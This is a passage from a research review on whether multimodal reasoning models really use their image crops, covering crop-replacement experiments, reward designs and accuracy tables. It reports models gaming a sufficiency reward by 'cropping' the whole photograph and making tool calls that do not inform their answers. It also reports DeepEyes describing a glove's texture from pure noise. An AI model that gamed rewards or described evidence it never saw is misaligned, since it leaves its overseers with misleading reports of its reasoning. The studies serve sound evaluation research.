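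Other tasks have fewer rules to check against. A reassembled jigsaw should contain exactly the original pieces, so a program could cut up the generated picture and look for each one. Checking is harder for models that plan an action by generating a hypothetical future frame, which the survey by Su, Xia and colleagues describes. For example, many slightly different pictures would be acceptable for a table after someone has moved a cup, and no simple rule separates them from a picture in which the cup has changed shape.

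For some pictures, a program could avoid the problem by producing them from the original pixels instead of having a model generate them. ThinkMorph's red boxes need only four coordinates each, and its jigsaws need only an order for the pieces.

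## Does the answer change when the crop is replaced? Two intervention studies

A crop copies the photograph exactly, but the model may answer without using it. Two groups have tested this in open models by replacing the crops and checking whether the answers change. Liu and colleagues tested DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner, then trained their own model to crop better. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner, Mini-o3 and Thyme.

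### Corrupting the text and the crops separately

Liu and colleagues corrupt either the text or the crops of a rollout, leave the other unchanged, and have the model answer again. They exclude rollouts without a crop.

They corrupt the text by having GPT-4o plant one mistake that supports a wrong option and change every mention to match. In the cart rollout, "green" might become "red" throughout. They corrupt the crops with random noise in the first version of the study and with misplaced regions in the revised version, which keeps noise as a check. They also try masking only the annotated target, so the crop around the cart would still show the street, but with a patch in the middle. They report the same overall pattern for all three methods.

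The textual effect is the accuracy after corrupting the text minus the accuracy before, and the visual effect is the same difference for the crops. Either effect can be written as:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{answers that went from wrong to right} - \text{answers that went from right to wrong}}{\text{all answers}}$$

Changes in opposite directions therefore cancel out, and a change from one wrong answer to another doesn't count.

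They test significance with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions where the answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. It gives the probability of an imbalance at least as large as the observed one if both directions were equally likely. On the attribute questions in V\*, noise changed two of DeepEyes's answers from right to wrong and none from wrong to right. The p-value is 0.5, the chance that two coin tosses land the same way, which is above the conventional significance threshold of 0.05.

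The table shows the results with noise, in percentage points.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy before (%) | Textual effect | Visual effect | p-value, visual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | V\* | 89.00 | −13.09 | −0.52 | 1.00 |
| DeepEyes | HR-Bench 4K | 76.25 | −13.25 | −0.63 | 0.33 |
| DeepEyes | HR-Bench 8K | 70.75 | −9.00 | +0.50 | 0.52 |
| Pixel Reasoner | V\* | 87.43 | −8.20 | +0.55 | 1.00 |
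| Pixel Reasoner | HR-Bench 4K | 76.06 | −4.51 | +0.14 | 1.00 |
| Pixel Reasoner | HR-Bench 8K | 73.72 | −3.16 | −0.69 | 0.46 |

All six textual effects are significant, with p-values below 0.004, and none of the visual effects in the table is. When Liu and colleagues split the benchmarks by question type, one visual effect was significant, a 2.04-point loss for Pixel Reasoner on single-object questions in HR-Bench 8K. Chance alone would produce about one such result in the 18 visual comparisons across the two models. Masking the target on V\* lowered accuracy by 0.52 points for DeepEyes and 1.09 points for Pixel Reasoner, or one and two questions respectively.

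Liu and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignore the visual evidence and appear to rely solely on their text. The results support the first claim better than the second. The planted mistake is a stronger corruption than the noise, because it supports a wrong answer, while the noise only removes evidence for the right one. A fairer visual counterpart would be a crop edited to make the cart red. DeepEyes also got 75.9% of V\* right even when its own reasoning contained a planted mistake, so something must often have outweighed the text, probably the original photograph, which neither corruption changed.

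### Could the crops have supported the answers?

Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o score the crops for relevance and sufficiency. To score relevance, GPT-4o judges whether the crops support everything in the model's answer. To score sufficiency, it tries to answer the question using only the crops and their coordinates, and may say that it doesn't know. The crops count as sufficient if its answer is correct. GPT-4o makes each judgment five times, and the majority decides.

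These are the percentages for V\*:

| Model | Question type | Accuracy | Relevant | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | Attribute | 90.4 | 75.7 | 85.4 |
| DeepEyes | Relative position | 86.8 | 10.5 | 19.4 |
| Pixel Reasoner | Attribute | 90.1 | 35.1 | 45.0 |
| Pixel Reasoner | Relative position | 83.3 | 12.5 | 34.7 |

DeepEyes usually makes a single crop, which on V\* covers an average of 0.7% of the image. A crop that small can rarely contain two separate objects, so it is seldom enough to work out their relative position. DeepEyes still answered 86.8% of the questions about relative position correctly, so most of these answers must have drawn on the original image.

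On the attribute questions, most of the crops did contain the evidence, yet replacing them with noise reduced DeepEyes's correct answers by only two. A reviewer who checked these crops would usually have found the right object but learned little about where the answer came from.

To check GPT-4o's judgments, people labelled every V\* rollout in the study and a sample from HR-Bench. They agreed with GPT-4o on 90–91% of the V\* judgments and 86–88% of the HR-Bench judgments. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was about 0.80 on V\* and 0.70–0.77 on HR-Bench. Agreement was generally lower on questions about several objects. For the relative-position questions, people judged only 10.5% of DeepEyes' crops sufficient, about half the share that GPT-4o did, so the mismatch between DeepEyes' crops and answers may be even larger than in the table.

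### A reward for small crops that contain the answer

Liu and colleagues then tried to fix the crops by adding a term to the reward:

$$R = r_{\text{acc}} + r_{\text{format}} + \alpha\, r_s\, r_m, \qquad r_m = \frac{\text{average image tokens in the group}}{\text{image tokens in this rollout}}$$

The sufficiency term $r_s$ is 1 if a judge model can answer the question correctly from the crops alone, and 0 otherwise. The size term $r_m$, which can't exceed 2, rewards rollouts whose crops use fewer tokens than the group average. $\alpha$ is 0.5.

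Suppose four rollouts on the cart question return crops of 256, 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens, for an average of 512, and one of the 256-token crops misses the cart. The other 256-token crop gets a bonus of 0.5 × 2 = 1. The 512-token crop gets 0.5, the 1,024-token crop gets 0.25 and the miss gets nothing. A second zoom adds tokens, which lowers the bonus. The bonus doesn't require a correct answer from the model being trained, so a rollout that crops the cart perfectly and then answers "red" still receives it.

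They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B a cold start on Pixel Reasoner's image examples, then trained it for 80 steps on the DeepEyes questions. To isolate the reward, they also trained versions from the same cold start with other rewards. On V\*, GPT-4o scored them as follows:

| Reward | Relevant (%) | Sufficient (%) | Total crop area (% of picture) | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and format only | 20.0 | 28.8 | 15 | 1.43 |
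| Pixel Reasoner's curiosity reward | 3.7 | 7.9 | 8 | 0.99 |
| Sufficiency without the size term | 25.7 | 58.1 | 199 | 2.00 |
| Sufficiency with the size term | 61.3 | 75.9 | 4 | 1.00 |

Without the size term, the model "cropped" the whole photograph twice. This gave the judge all the evidence in the photograph, so the model did not have to find anything. When the size term was included, the crops became small and useful.

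The curiosity reward did worst, and its crops were almost never sufficient. The comparison may be a bit unfair, since the released Pixel Reasoner, trained with the same kind of reward on its own data, reaches 41.0% sufficiency. The poor result still fits the worry about tool bonuses.

Better crops did not reliably make the model more accurate. It scored 91.1% on V\*, compared with 89.0% for DeepEyes and 85.9% for Pixel Reasoner. But it scored 72.5% on HR-Bench 4K, below DeepEyes's 76.3%. Liu and colleagues found no consistent relationship between crop quality and accuracy across their models and tasks.

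There is also little evidence that the model depends on its improved crops. Replacing them with noise lowered its V\* score by 3.14 points (six questions, p = 0.07). Its score rose by 1.01 points on HR-Bench 4K and fell by 1.38 on HR-Bench 8K. Liu and colleagues interpret the lower p-value on V\* as a sign that crops now matter more. They may be right, but the effect isn't significant, and showing that the two models differ would require a test that compares them directly. The weak result isn't surprising, because the bonus depends on whether the judge can answer from the crop, regardless of whether the trained model does.

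The reward also makes training depend on the judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which has to answer a question for every set of crops. The judge comes from the same family as the model in training, so the two may share weaknesses. If it guesses correctly from a poor crop, training reinforces that crop. Liu and colleagues reduced this risk in their evaluation by using a different judge and human labels, and the new model scored higher than DeepEyes on V\* with both. But the human labels suggest that the automatic scores may be somewhat lenient. On the relative-position questions, GPT-4o rated 55.3% of the new model's crops sufficient, while people rated 38.2% sufficient.

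### Six models with random crops

Wang and colleagues distinguish three routes to an answer. It can come directly from the original picture, it can come from what the crop shows, or the mere act of zooming can affect it, for example by making the model more confident in its first guess. They try to separate these routes with three kinds of intervention:

- Remove the tool and have the same model answer directly.
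- Replace every crop with one from a random place in the same picture, while the model is working.
- Replace one crop, keep everything before it identical, and measure how the model's preference among the answer options changes.

They replace crops during the rollout, instead of editing a finished one, because text written after a real crop can reveal what the crop showed. If the model has already written "the cart is green", replacing the crop doesn't remove that information. Liu and colleagues' design has this weakness in rollouts with several zooms, although most of their rollouts had only one.

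The five benchmarks are V\*, HR-Bench 4K and 8K, VisualProbe and MME-RealWorld-Lite. The table shows percentage accuracy on V\* and the share of random-crop rollouts that reached the limit of 12 tool calls. DeepEyes scores lower here than in the previous study because the test set-ups differ.

| Model | Real crops | No tools | Random crops | Change with random crops | Reached the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
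| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | +0.5 | 0% |
| Thyme | 83.2 | 80.2 | 82.2 | −1.0 | 0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 84.8 | 81.2 | 82.7 | −2.1 | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 86.4 | 82.0 | 38.2 | −48.2 | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1 | 84.2 | 30.4 | −60.7 | 59.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 87.8 | 82.3 | 23.6 | −64.2 | 84.8% |

DeepEyes does equally well with real crops, random crops and no crops. Thyme's result looks similar but means much less, because Thyme made only about 0.1 tool calls per V\* question, so most questions had no crop to replace.

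The tool's benefit also varies by benchmark. On VisualProbe, it adds nothing for DeepEyes but 21.3 points for Mini-o3. On MME-RealWorld-Lite, it adds 10.0 points for Pixel Reasoner but lowers Qwen3-VL-8B's score by 3.7 points.

### Why three models collapse

The large drops for Mini-o3 and the two Qwen3-VL models come partly from how these models react to a bad crop. In one example, the question asks what material a glove is made of. When a random crop doesn't show the glove, Mini-o3 writes that it seems to have missed it and tries another box. That would be sensible with a real tool, but here the next crop is random too, and the model keeps trying. Mini-o3's average number of calls rises from 2.1 to 9.1, and a rollout that reaches the limit without an answer counts as wrong.

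To measure how much of the drop comes from missing answers, Wang and colleagues repeated the V\* test but required the model to answer when it reached the limit.

| Model | Random crops | Random crops, forced answer | No tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 38.2 | 69.6 | 82.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.4 | 73.0 | 84.2 |
| Mini-o3 | 23.6 | 36.6 | 82.3 |

Forcing an answer recovers about 70% of the drop for Qwen3-VL-8B and 65% for Qwen3-VL-4B, but only 20% for Mini-o3. Wang and colleagues suggest that the rest of the drop reflects the loss of useful evidence, though they say other reactions may contribute.

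Lost evidence probably doesn't explain the whole drop in accuracy. If random crops only withheld evidence, a model forced to answer should do about as well as it does without tools. Instead, Qwen3-VL-8B scores 11 points below its tool-free accuracy and Mini-o3 scores 46 below. A dozen wrong crops seem to lower accuracy in themselves, perhaps because they distract the model or make it rely less on the original picture.

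The collapse therefore shows that the crops influence what these models do next, but it greatly overstates how much the crops normally contribute. Mini-o3's score on V\* falls by 64.2 points when the crops are random, but by only 5.5 when the tool is removed.

The effect also depends on what replaces the crop. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 60.7 points with random crops but 29.3 with plain black images. In the glove example, it treated a black image as a technical fault and answered "rubber" from the original photograph. DeepEyes also answered "rubber" after receiving pure noise, but it described the glove's texture as smooth and pliable even though the noise showed no glove.

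### Visual Evidence Gain

A final answer is a crude measure, because a crop can make a model much more confident without changing the option it chooses. Wang and colleagues therefore look at the probabilities of the options in multiple-choice questions. They stop the rollout, insert the marker that opens an answer and read the probability of each option. From these they compute a gap:

$$g = P(\text{correct option}) - P(\text{most likely wrong option})$$

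The gap is close to 1 when the model is sure of the right answer and negative when it prefers a wrong one. They measure it before a tool call ($g_{i-1}$), after the real crop ($g_i^{\text{real}}$), and after a random crop in its place ($g_i^{\text{cf}}$, for "counterfactual"). Visual Evidence Gain, or VEG, is the change caused by the real crop minus the change caused by the random one:

$$\text{VEG}_i = (g_i^{\text{real}} - g_{i-1}) - (g_i^{\text{cf}} - g_{i-1}) = g_i^{\text{real}} - g_i^{\text{cf}}$$

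Both versions contain the same text and tool call, so any effect of the call itself cancels out. Each value is an average over three random crops.

Suppose the cart question has four options and the model gives these probabilities:

| Moment | Green | Most likely wrong option | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the zoom | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| After the real crop | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| After a random crop | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.42 |

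The real crop raises the gap by 0.55 and the random crop raises it by 0.12, so VEG, the difference, is 0.43. The 0.55 alone would overstate the crop's effect by 0.12, the amount the model gained just by zooming.

For DeepEyes on V\*, nearly all of the rise is of this kind. These are averages over tool calls:

| Model | Rise after real crop | Rise after random crop | VEG | Calls with VEG near zero | Calls made when already sure |
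|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.412 | 0.359 | 0.053 | 81% | 37% |
| Mini-o3 | 0.113 | 0.051 | 0.063 | 29% | 21% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.198 | 56% | 64% |

"Near zero" means within 0.01 of zero, and "already sure" means the gap was above 0.95 before the call. A random crop raises the gap for DeepEyes almost as much as a real one does. Part of that rise may come from the measurement. DeepEyes normally calls its tool after the first passage, so an answer forced at that point may be less settled than usual. This wouldn't affect VEG, where the earlier reading cancels out. *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (2026) applies the same idea in training by keeping the tool calls and removing the returned images.

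Qwen3-VL-8B benefits a lot from its crops when it is unsure, with VEG averaging 0.55 for those calls and about zero for the rest. Its crops can also mislead it, and VEG averages −0.20 in rollouts that end in a wrong answer. Mini-o3's first crop is its most useful. VEG averages 0.104 for that crop and 0.011 from the fourth call onwards. Few of the later crops seem to help, though this may be because long searches occur on harder questions.

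The measure works best with multiple-choice questions. For the open-ended questions in VisualProbe, Wang and colleagues use the probability of the correct text instead. The results point in the same direction but vary too widely for the researchers to apply the same thresholds.

### Which rollouts produce the gain

Wang and colleagues use these measurements to sort rollouts into four groups:

- "No-call": the model never zooms.
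- "Calling without looking": the model was already sure of the right answer before its first zoom, or none of its crops had a VEG of at least 0.01.
- "Looking without planning": at least one crop helped, but the model kept zooming after it was sure or reached the call limit.
- "Calibrated": the model was unsure, at least one crop helped, and it stopped in time.

They then calculate how much each group contributes to a model's overall gain from having the tool. A group's contribution is its share of the rollouts multiplied by its average gain over answering without tools. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the calibrated group makes up 20.9% of rollouts and gains 36.2 points on average, so it contributes 7.6 points. The table shows each group's share of rollouts on V\*, with its contribution in percentage points in brackets.

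| Model | No-call | Calling without looking | Looking without planning | Calibrated | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4% (0.0) | 72.8% (−0.5) | 0.0% (0.0) | 7.9% (+0.5) | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1% (−0.2) | 58.6% (+2.0) | 4.2% (−0.9) | 24.1% (+3.5) | +4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2% (−0.5) | 70.7% (−0.2) | 3.1% (−0.1) | 20.9% (+7.6) | +6.9 |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5% (−0.3) | 34.6% (+1.9) | 9.9% (+0.6) | 45.0% (+3.3) | +5.5 |

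In every model with a gain, most of it comes from the calibrated group. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern for Mini-o3 and Qwen3-VL-8B on HR-Bench 4K.

This finding follows partly from the definitions. VEG measures movement towards the correct option, so the calibrated group consists of rollouts where the model was not yet sure of the right answer and a crop moved it towards that answer. Such a group would almost have to show a gain. The group sizes are more informative. On V\*, DeepEyes made calibrated use of its crops in only about 15 of 191 rollouts, and Mini-o3 did so in about 86.

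The numbers behind each contribution are also small. Mini-o3's 3.3 points amount to about six questions.

The groups can also be checked without VEG. In about 58% of the "calling without looking" rollouts, the model stated its final answer before its first zoom, as DeepEyes did with the green cart. It did so in about 28% of rollouts in the calibrated group.

Some of the behaviour that Wang and colleagues count as poor planning may be reasonable. They criticise Mini-o3 because 38% of its crops cover less than 4% of the picture. But the 200-by-200 crop around the cart covers 1.1% of its photograph, and most people would call it a good crop. Their evidence on stopping is stronger. In a larger set of 1,528 Mini-o3 rollouts with real crops, 20 reached the call limit, and none gave an answer on the last turn.

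### Is outcome reward to blame?

Wang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning on outcomes alone causes both kinds of failure, because a correct answer gets the same reward whether the model used its crop, ignored it or added redundant zooms.

They call this a hypothesis, and their experiments don't test it. All six models had already been trained, on different data and in some cases from different starting models. A proper test would train the same model on the same questions and change only the reward.

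The comparison between DeepEyes and Mini-o3 doesn't fit the hypothesis very well. Mini-o3, which had an outcome reward without a tool bonus, has the largest calibrated share, and DeepEyes, which had a bonus for zooming, has the smallest. The bonus might be the problem, but Mini-o3 also had harder questions, a cold start and smaller input images, any of which could have taught it to rely on its crops.

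### What an unchanged answer means

If a model gives the same answer after someone replaces its crop, it may have ignored the crop. It may also have looked at the crop but not needed it, because the original picture was clear enough. Or the real crop may have been no more useful than the replacement, as when both show bare pavement.

Wang and colleagues put all these cases under "calling without looking", but the VEG measurements help separate them. On V\*, about 135 of Qwen3-VL-8B's rollouts fall in that group, and in about 125 of them the model was sure of the right answer before it zoomed. Its crops were mostly unnecessary, so that label is too harsh for them. DeepEyes has about 139 rollouts in the group but was sure of the right answer beforehand in only about 56. In the other 83 or so, a crop could have helped, but none did.

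The VisualProbe results are further evidence against the idea that DeepEyes just didn't need its crops. DeepEyes answers only 42.9% of the questions correctly with its own crops, so the whole picture is often not enough. Yet it also scores 42.9% without tools and 44.2% with random crops. Either its own crops usually miss the target, or it doesn't use them when they contain it. The masking test on V\* suggests that the second problem exists, at least on easier questions, since covering the target inside the crop changed almost nothing.

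Neither study used a crop that contradicts the original picture. The replacements were noise, black images, masks and random regions, which all remove evidence. A model that looks carefully at both pictures could reasonably still answer "green" when the crop is noise, but a close-up of a red cart should at least make it less confident. What the model writes about a replaced crop is another clue, as in the glove example, and Zhao and colleagues test this more systematically.

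The same model can also depend on its crops for some questions and not for others. Random crops lowered Pixel Reasoner's score by 2.1 points on V\* but by 15.1 on MME-RealWorld-Lite. On *VisualNeedle*, which uses crowded scenes, replacing the crops with black, blurred or pixelated ones removed much of the benefit of zooming. With random crops, GPT-5.4 scored 23.67% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 25.67%, below their scores with real crops but above their scores without tools. Some random crops may have contained the target, so the benchmark also includes a version in which the crops deliberately avoid it.

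## Three experiments on where the accuracy gain comes from

Replacing a crop can show whether an answer depended on it, but not why a model is more accurate after reinforcement learning than before. Training can improve how the model reads the whole picture as well as how it zooms. A text-only version of DeepEyes gained nearly as much on V\* as the version with the zoom tool, which suggests that zooming was not the main cause of the gain. That comparison used only the final scores of two separately trained models. Three studies from 2026 examine the question in more detail. They test a model with and without its tool throughout training, look for questions that finished agents can solve only with tools, and train a model to request crops it never receives.

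### Testing every checkpoint twice

For *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues trained two models using GRPO with an outcome reward and no bonus for tool use. Qwen3-VL-8B had already learned to use a zoom tool before this training, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B had not. Both were trained on about 15,000 questions, most of them from the training sets of Thyme and Mini-o3. The researchers tested the starting models and 20 checkpoints from each training run on V\*, HR-Bench 4K and 8K, and the three levels of VisualProbe.

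Each checkpoint answered every question twice. The first time, it had only the picture and the question. The second time, the prompt also described a zoom tool, which the model could use or ignore. The difference between the two accuracies is the gap:

$$G = \text{Acc}_{\text{with tool}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without tool}}$$

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right without the tool. With the tool, it correctly answers 8 of the 30 questions it had missed, but gets 4 of the original 70 wrong. Its total rises to 74, so the gap is +4 points. An ordinary benchmark score would show only the 74.

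Some of these changes can happen without any zooming, because the tool's description makes the prompt longer and may distract the model. Ma and colleagues therefore separate the questions where the model called the tool from those where it didn't. The 12 changed answers might divide like this:

| | After a call | Without a call |
|---|---|---|
| Rescued | 6 | 2 |
| Broken | 3 | 1 |

The gap is then 6 + 2 − 3 − 1 = 4. Each of the four numbers is a product of three factors. For example, the 6 answers rescued by a call could come from 30 failures if the model makes a call on half of them and answers correctly after 40% of those calls, since 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.06. If calls rescue fewer answers later in training, there may be fewer failures left, the model may zoom less often, or its zooms may work less well.

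Now suppose training raises the tool-free score to 80. The tool rescues 5 of the 20 remaining failures and breaks 1 of the 80 successes, so the score with the tool is 84. That is ten points higher than before, but the gap is still +4, so the whole improvement would have appeared without the tool. The tool now both breaks and rescues fewer answers.

### How much of the improvement came from the tool

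The real models moved in a similar way. These are percentages averaged over the six benchmarks, except for the gap, which is in percentage points:

| | Qwen2.5-VL, before | Qwen2.5-VL, after | Qwen3-VL, before | Qwen3-VL, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the tool | 48.36 | 63.36 | 52.99 | 69.31 |
| Accuracy with the tool | 41.93 | 65.35 | 61.24 | 74.23 |
| Gap | −6.43 | +1.99 | +8.25 | +4.92 |
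| Failures rescued, when the model zoomed | 9.67 | 13.24 | 41.05 | 36.58 |
| Successes broken, when the model zoomed | 39.82 | 4.38 | 15.67 | 6.80 |

Ma and colleagues put the tool's share at 30% for Qwen2.5-VL and 22% for Qwen3-VL. To calculate it, they record at every checkpoint how far the tool-free accuracy has moved from its starting value, and how far the gap has moved from its own. They add up the sizes of these movements over the whole of training, giving $B_{\text{free}}$ for the tool-free accuracy and $B_{\text{gap}}$ for the gap:

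$$S_{\text{tool}} = \frac{B_{\text{gap}}}{B_{\text{free}} + B_{\text{gap}}}$$

They conclude that more than 70% of the learning progress is tool-free improvement. But this formula counts a shrinking gap between accuracy with and without the tool in the same way as a growing one, so the result isn't really a share of the improvement. Qwen3-VL's accuracy rose by 13.0 points with the tool and 16.3 points without it, so the tool's advantage shrank by 3.3 points. The 22% therefore measures the size of a decrease in that advantage.

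Qwen2.5-VL gained 23.4 points with the tool, of which 8.4 (about 36%) came from the change in the gap between its accuracy with and without the tool. Of those 8.4 points, 6.4 only made up for the untrained model doing worse with the tool than without it. The remaining 2 points are the tool's net benefit at the end of training.

Qwen3-VL is still 4.9 points more accurate with the zoom tool, and Wang and colleagues also found large effects when they replaced its crops. The gap shrank because the model now answers more questions from the whole picture and needs the tool on fewer of them.

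### Mostly less harm

The clearest change in both models is that zooming turns fewer right answers into wrong ones after training. When Qwen2.5-VL zoomed on a question it could answer directly, it got the question wrong 40% of the time before training and 4% after. For Qwen3-VL, the rate fell from 16% to 7%. The rescue rates barely changed, and their 95% confidence intervals before and after training overlap for both models.

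The rescue rate is a slightly unfair measure, because the questions that remain unsolved late in training are harder than those unsolved early on. Ma and colleagues checked this by following the questions each model failed before training. On that fixed set, the models answered correctly after zooming much more often as training went on. But on the questions they still couldn't answer without the tool, the rate hardly improved. Much of the apparent progress therefore came from questions where the model no longer needed to zoom.

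For Qwen2.5-VL, much of the initial harm may have come from the prompt. The untrained model averaged 48.4% accuracy without the tool's description and 42.2% when it could zoom. When the researchers showed it the description but forbade it to use the tool, it still averaged only 42.6%. Qwen3-VL lost more in this test, 13 points, but it had already learned to use a working tool, so the ban itself may have caused part of the loss.

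Practice with the tool doesn't seem to explain the tool-free improvement either. Ma and colleagues also trained both models on the same questions without the tool. Qwen2.5-VL reached 64.4% tool-free accuracy, compared with 63.6% in the matched run with the tool. For Qwen3-VL, the figures were 67.8% and 68.1%. The team had frozen the image encoder, so the language part of each model must have learned to make better use of the same visual tokens. Some of the gain could also come from learning to give answers in the expected form.

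*Thinking Once Is Enough* (2026) considers these results together with those from the text-only version of DeepEyes and draws the same conclusion, that part of the improvement comes from changes in the model rather than from new visual information. The two experiments support each other because one trains a separate model without the tool and the other removes the tool from a model that has it.

### Missed zooms and wasted ones

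Average accuracy doesn't show how often a good zoom would have helped. Ma and colleagues took three of the benchmarks and collected questions that Qwen2.5-VL failed without the tool both before and after training. It still failed 370 of these questions with the tool available. It never zoomed on 271 of those 370. Two of the researchers examined a random 100 of the 271 and judged that the model should have zoomed on 82 of them.

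In the other 99 cases, the model zoomed and still got the answer wrong. The crop missed the target in 52 of them. In 37, the crop contained enough evidence for a person to answer the question. In the last 10, the target was hard to make out even in the right crop.

So the tool contributed little partly because the model skipped zooms that could have helped. To encourage zooming, the researchers tried a reward bonus of 0.1 when the model called the tool and answered correctly, the same condition as in DeepEyes. Qwen2.5-VL then zoomed more, both on questions it could already answer and on those it couldn't. The zooms corrected more wrong answers but also made more right answers wrong. Qwen3-VL behaved about the same with or without the bonus.

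Two PhD students and Gemini 3 Pro reviewed all 269 answers that the trained models got wrong without the zoom tool and right after calling it. They agreed that the crop had helped in 93% of Qwen3-VL's cases and 63% of Qwen2.5-VL's. In the other 30 of Qwen2.5-VL's 82 cases, the crop may not have contributed, because the second attempt also had a different prompt and an extra round of reasoning, and either can change an answer.

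These results cover one tool and two models from the same family, and the researchers don't claim more. Later work has started to build on them. *$R^2$* (2026), for example, accepts that access to the tool brings limited benefit. It sorts benchmark questions by how useful the tool is, then trains a model to make fewer redundant calls.

### Can agents solve more problems with tools?

An average gap near zero could mean that a tool changes nothing, or that it lets a model solve some new problems but makes it fail others it would have solved without the tool. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, look at individual problems to distinguish these cases. They tested Thyme and DeepEyesV2, which both write Python code to edit pictures or calculate, on 15 benchmarks in four categories: real-world photographs, text in images, charts, and mathematics.

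They ran each agent normally, then again with a prompt that forbids code. For comparison, they also trained a text-only model from Qwen2.5-VL-7B on DeepEyesV2's training data, after a larger model had rewritten the examples to remove every tool call. The table gives accuracies in percent on six of the benchmarks. TreeBench tests detailed reasoning about photographs, and MathVerse and WeMath test mathematics with diagrams.

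| Benchmark | Thyme | Thyme, no tools | DeepEyesV2 | DeepEyesV2, no tools | Text-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\* | 82.7 | 83.8 | 82.2 | 80.6 | 83.2 |
| HR-Bench 8K | 72.5 | 72.3 | 72.3 | 71.1 | 72.5 |
| TreeBench | 38.8 | 37.5 | 41.5 | 33.1 | 42.2 |
| ChartQA | 87.7 | 87.2 | 88.1 | 83.3 | 83.4 |
| MathVerse | 47.3 | 41.6 | 52.2 | 48.6 | 51.6 |
| WeMath | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.8 | 43.1 | 46.3 |

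Neither agent is consistently better with its tools. DeepEyesV2 gains 8.4 points on TreeBench and loses 5.3 on WeMath. Even on TreeBench, the text-only model does slightly better, so a model could learn the missing ability without tools.

Guo and colleagues then count how many of the problems each agent solved with tools could also be solved by the same agent without tools or by the text-only model. The share is 93.2% for DeepEyesV2 and 96.0% for Thyme. They conclude that tools did little to enlarge the set of solvable problems.

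The Thyme figure is much weaker evidence than it looks, because Thyme rarely used its tools. It made a call on about 800 of some 28,000 questions, or 3%. Most of the problems counted as solved with tools therefore involved no tool, so Thyme could be expected to solve them again without one. On MathVerse, Thyme lost 5.7 points when the prompt forbade code, but it had called a tool on only 48 of 3,940 questions, so nearly all of that loss must come from the prompt itself.

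DeepEyesV2 is the better test because it called a tool on almost every question. Its 93.2% overlap is measured against two alternatives combined, which makes overlap more likely than with one. The benchmark results imply an overlap of about 85% when the only alternative is DeepEyesV2's own attempt without tools. The remaining 15% is roughly 2,600 problems.

But the tools also cost it about as many. Over all the questions where DeepEyesV2 called a tool, the two attempts compare as follows:

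| With tools | Without tools | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 52.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 29.0% |
| Right | Wrong | 9.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 9.4% |

Access to tools changed whether the answer was right on nearly a fifth of the questions, but produced no net gain. Some of these changes are probably due to chance. Guo and colleagues report that overall scores varied by at most 1.3 points when they repeated the tests, but they don't report how many individual answers changed. On MathVision, a hard mathematics benchmark, 25.7% of DeepEyesV2's correct answers were to questions that both alternatives got wrong, the largest such share in the results. But its accuracy there was 28.4% with tools and 28.5% without, so lucky answers could explain much of that share.

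### Helpful calls that the model didn't need

One of the study's examples is again about the material of a glove. The agent writes a Python snippet that loads and displays the original photograph without cropping or enlarging it, and then answers. The log contains a tool call and a returned image, but the model already had that image.

To see how common this is, Guo and colleagues had another model, Qwen3-VL-30B, classify what each call contributed, and checked 40% of its judgments by hand. On V\*, it classified 53% of DeepEyesV2's calls as failing or contributing nothing, 24% as only confirming what DeepEyesV2 had already concluded, and 12% as real contributions, where the output was new, correct and properly used. Across all benchmarks, DeepEyesV2 could solve 59.7% of the problems in this last group without tools. So a call can supply new information that the model uses correctly, and still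 not change whether the answer is right.

They also edited finished attempts just before the final answer. One edit blanked out the result of the agent's tool call, and the other deleted the call but kept the result. On V\*, DeepEyesV2 scored 82.2% with both, 83.8% without the results and 81.7% without the calls, so the returned images seem to have added nothing. On MathVerse, where code can do arithmetic, the corresponding scores were 52.2%, 48.0% and 40.2%, so the results did matter. Guo and colleagues take the larger loss from deleting the calls as a sign that DeepEyesV2 relies on the format of a tool call. Another possible explanation is that a bare result is hard to interpret without the code that produced it.

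### Training a model that never receives the crop

Blanking out results in a finished attempt puts the model in a situation that it never met in training, which could lower its accuracy for that reason alone. In *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, Shao, Yang and colleagues avoid this by removing the images during training as well. Their method, TextCall, works like this for the cart question:

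1. The model writes that the cart is too small to judge, and writes code to crop the area around it.
2. The program returns a short line of text, which says that the image output was skipped.
3. The model continues from that text and answers.

The original photograph stays in the context throughout. TextCall therefore tests whether a second, closer view adds anything to the first one.

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on examples from the DeepEyesV2 cold start, once with the returned images and once with the placeholder. They ran this comparison with 9,500 examples, updating a small set of added weights, and again with 65,000, updating the whole model. They tested each model under the same condition it was trained in, with either the images or the placeholder. The last column averages six benchmarks: the three shown, a general test called MMStar, and the two halves of CV-Bench, which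 test 2D and 3D spatial reasoning.

| Model | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K | Six-benchmark mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,500 examples, with images | 71.7 | 63.0 | 54.0 | 64.4 |
| 9,500 examples, TextCall | 77.0 | 71.5 | 67.0 | 68.6 |
| 65,000 examples, with images | 78.5 | 69.3 | 64.4 | 69.8 |
| 65,000 examples, TextCall | 78.0 | 73.1 | 67.5 | 71.2 |
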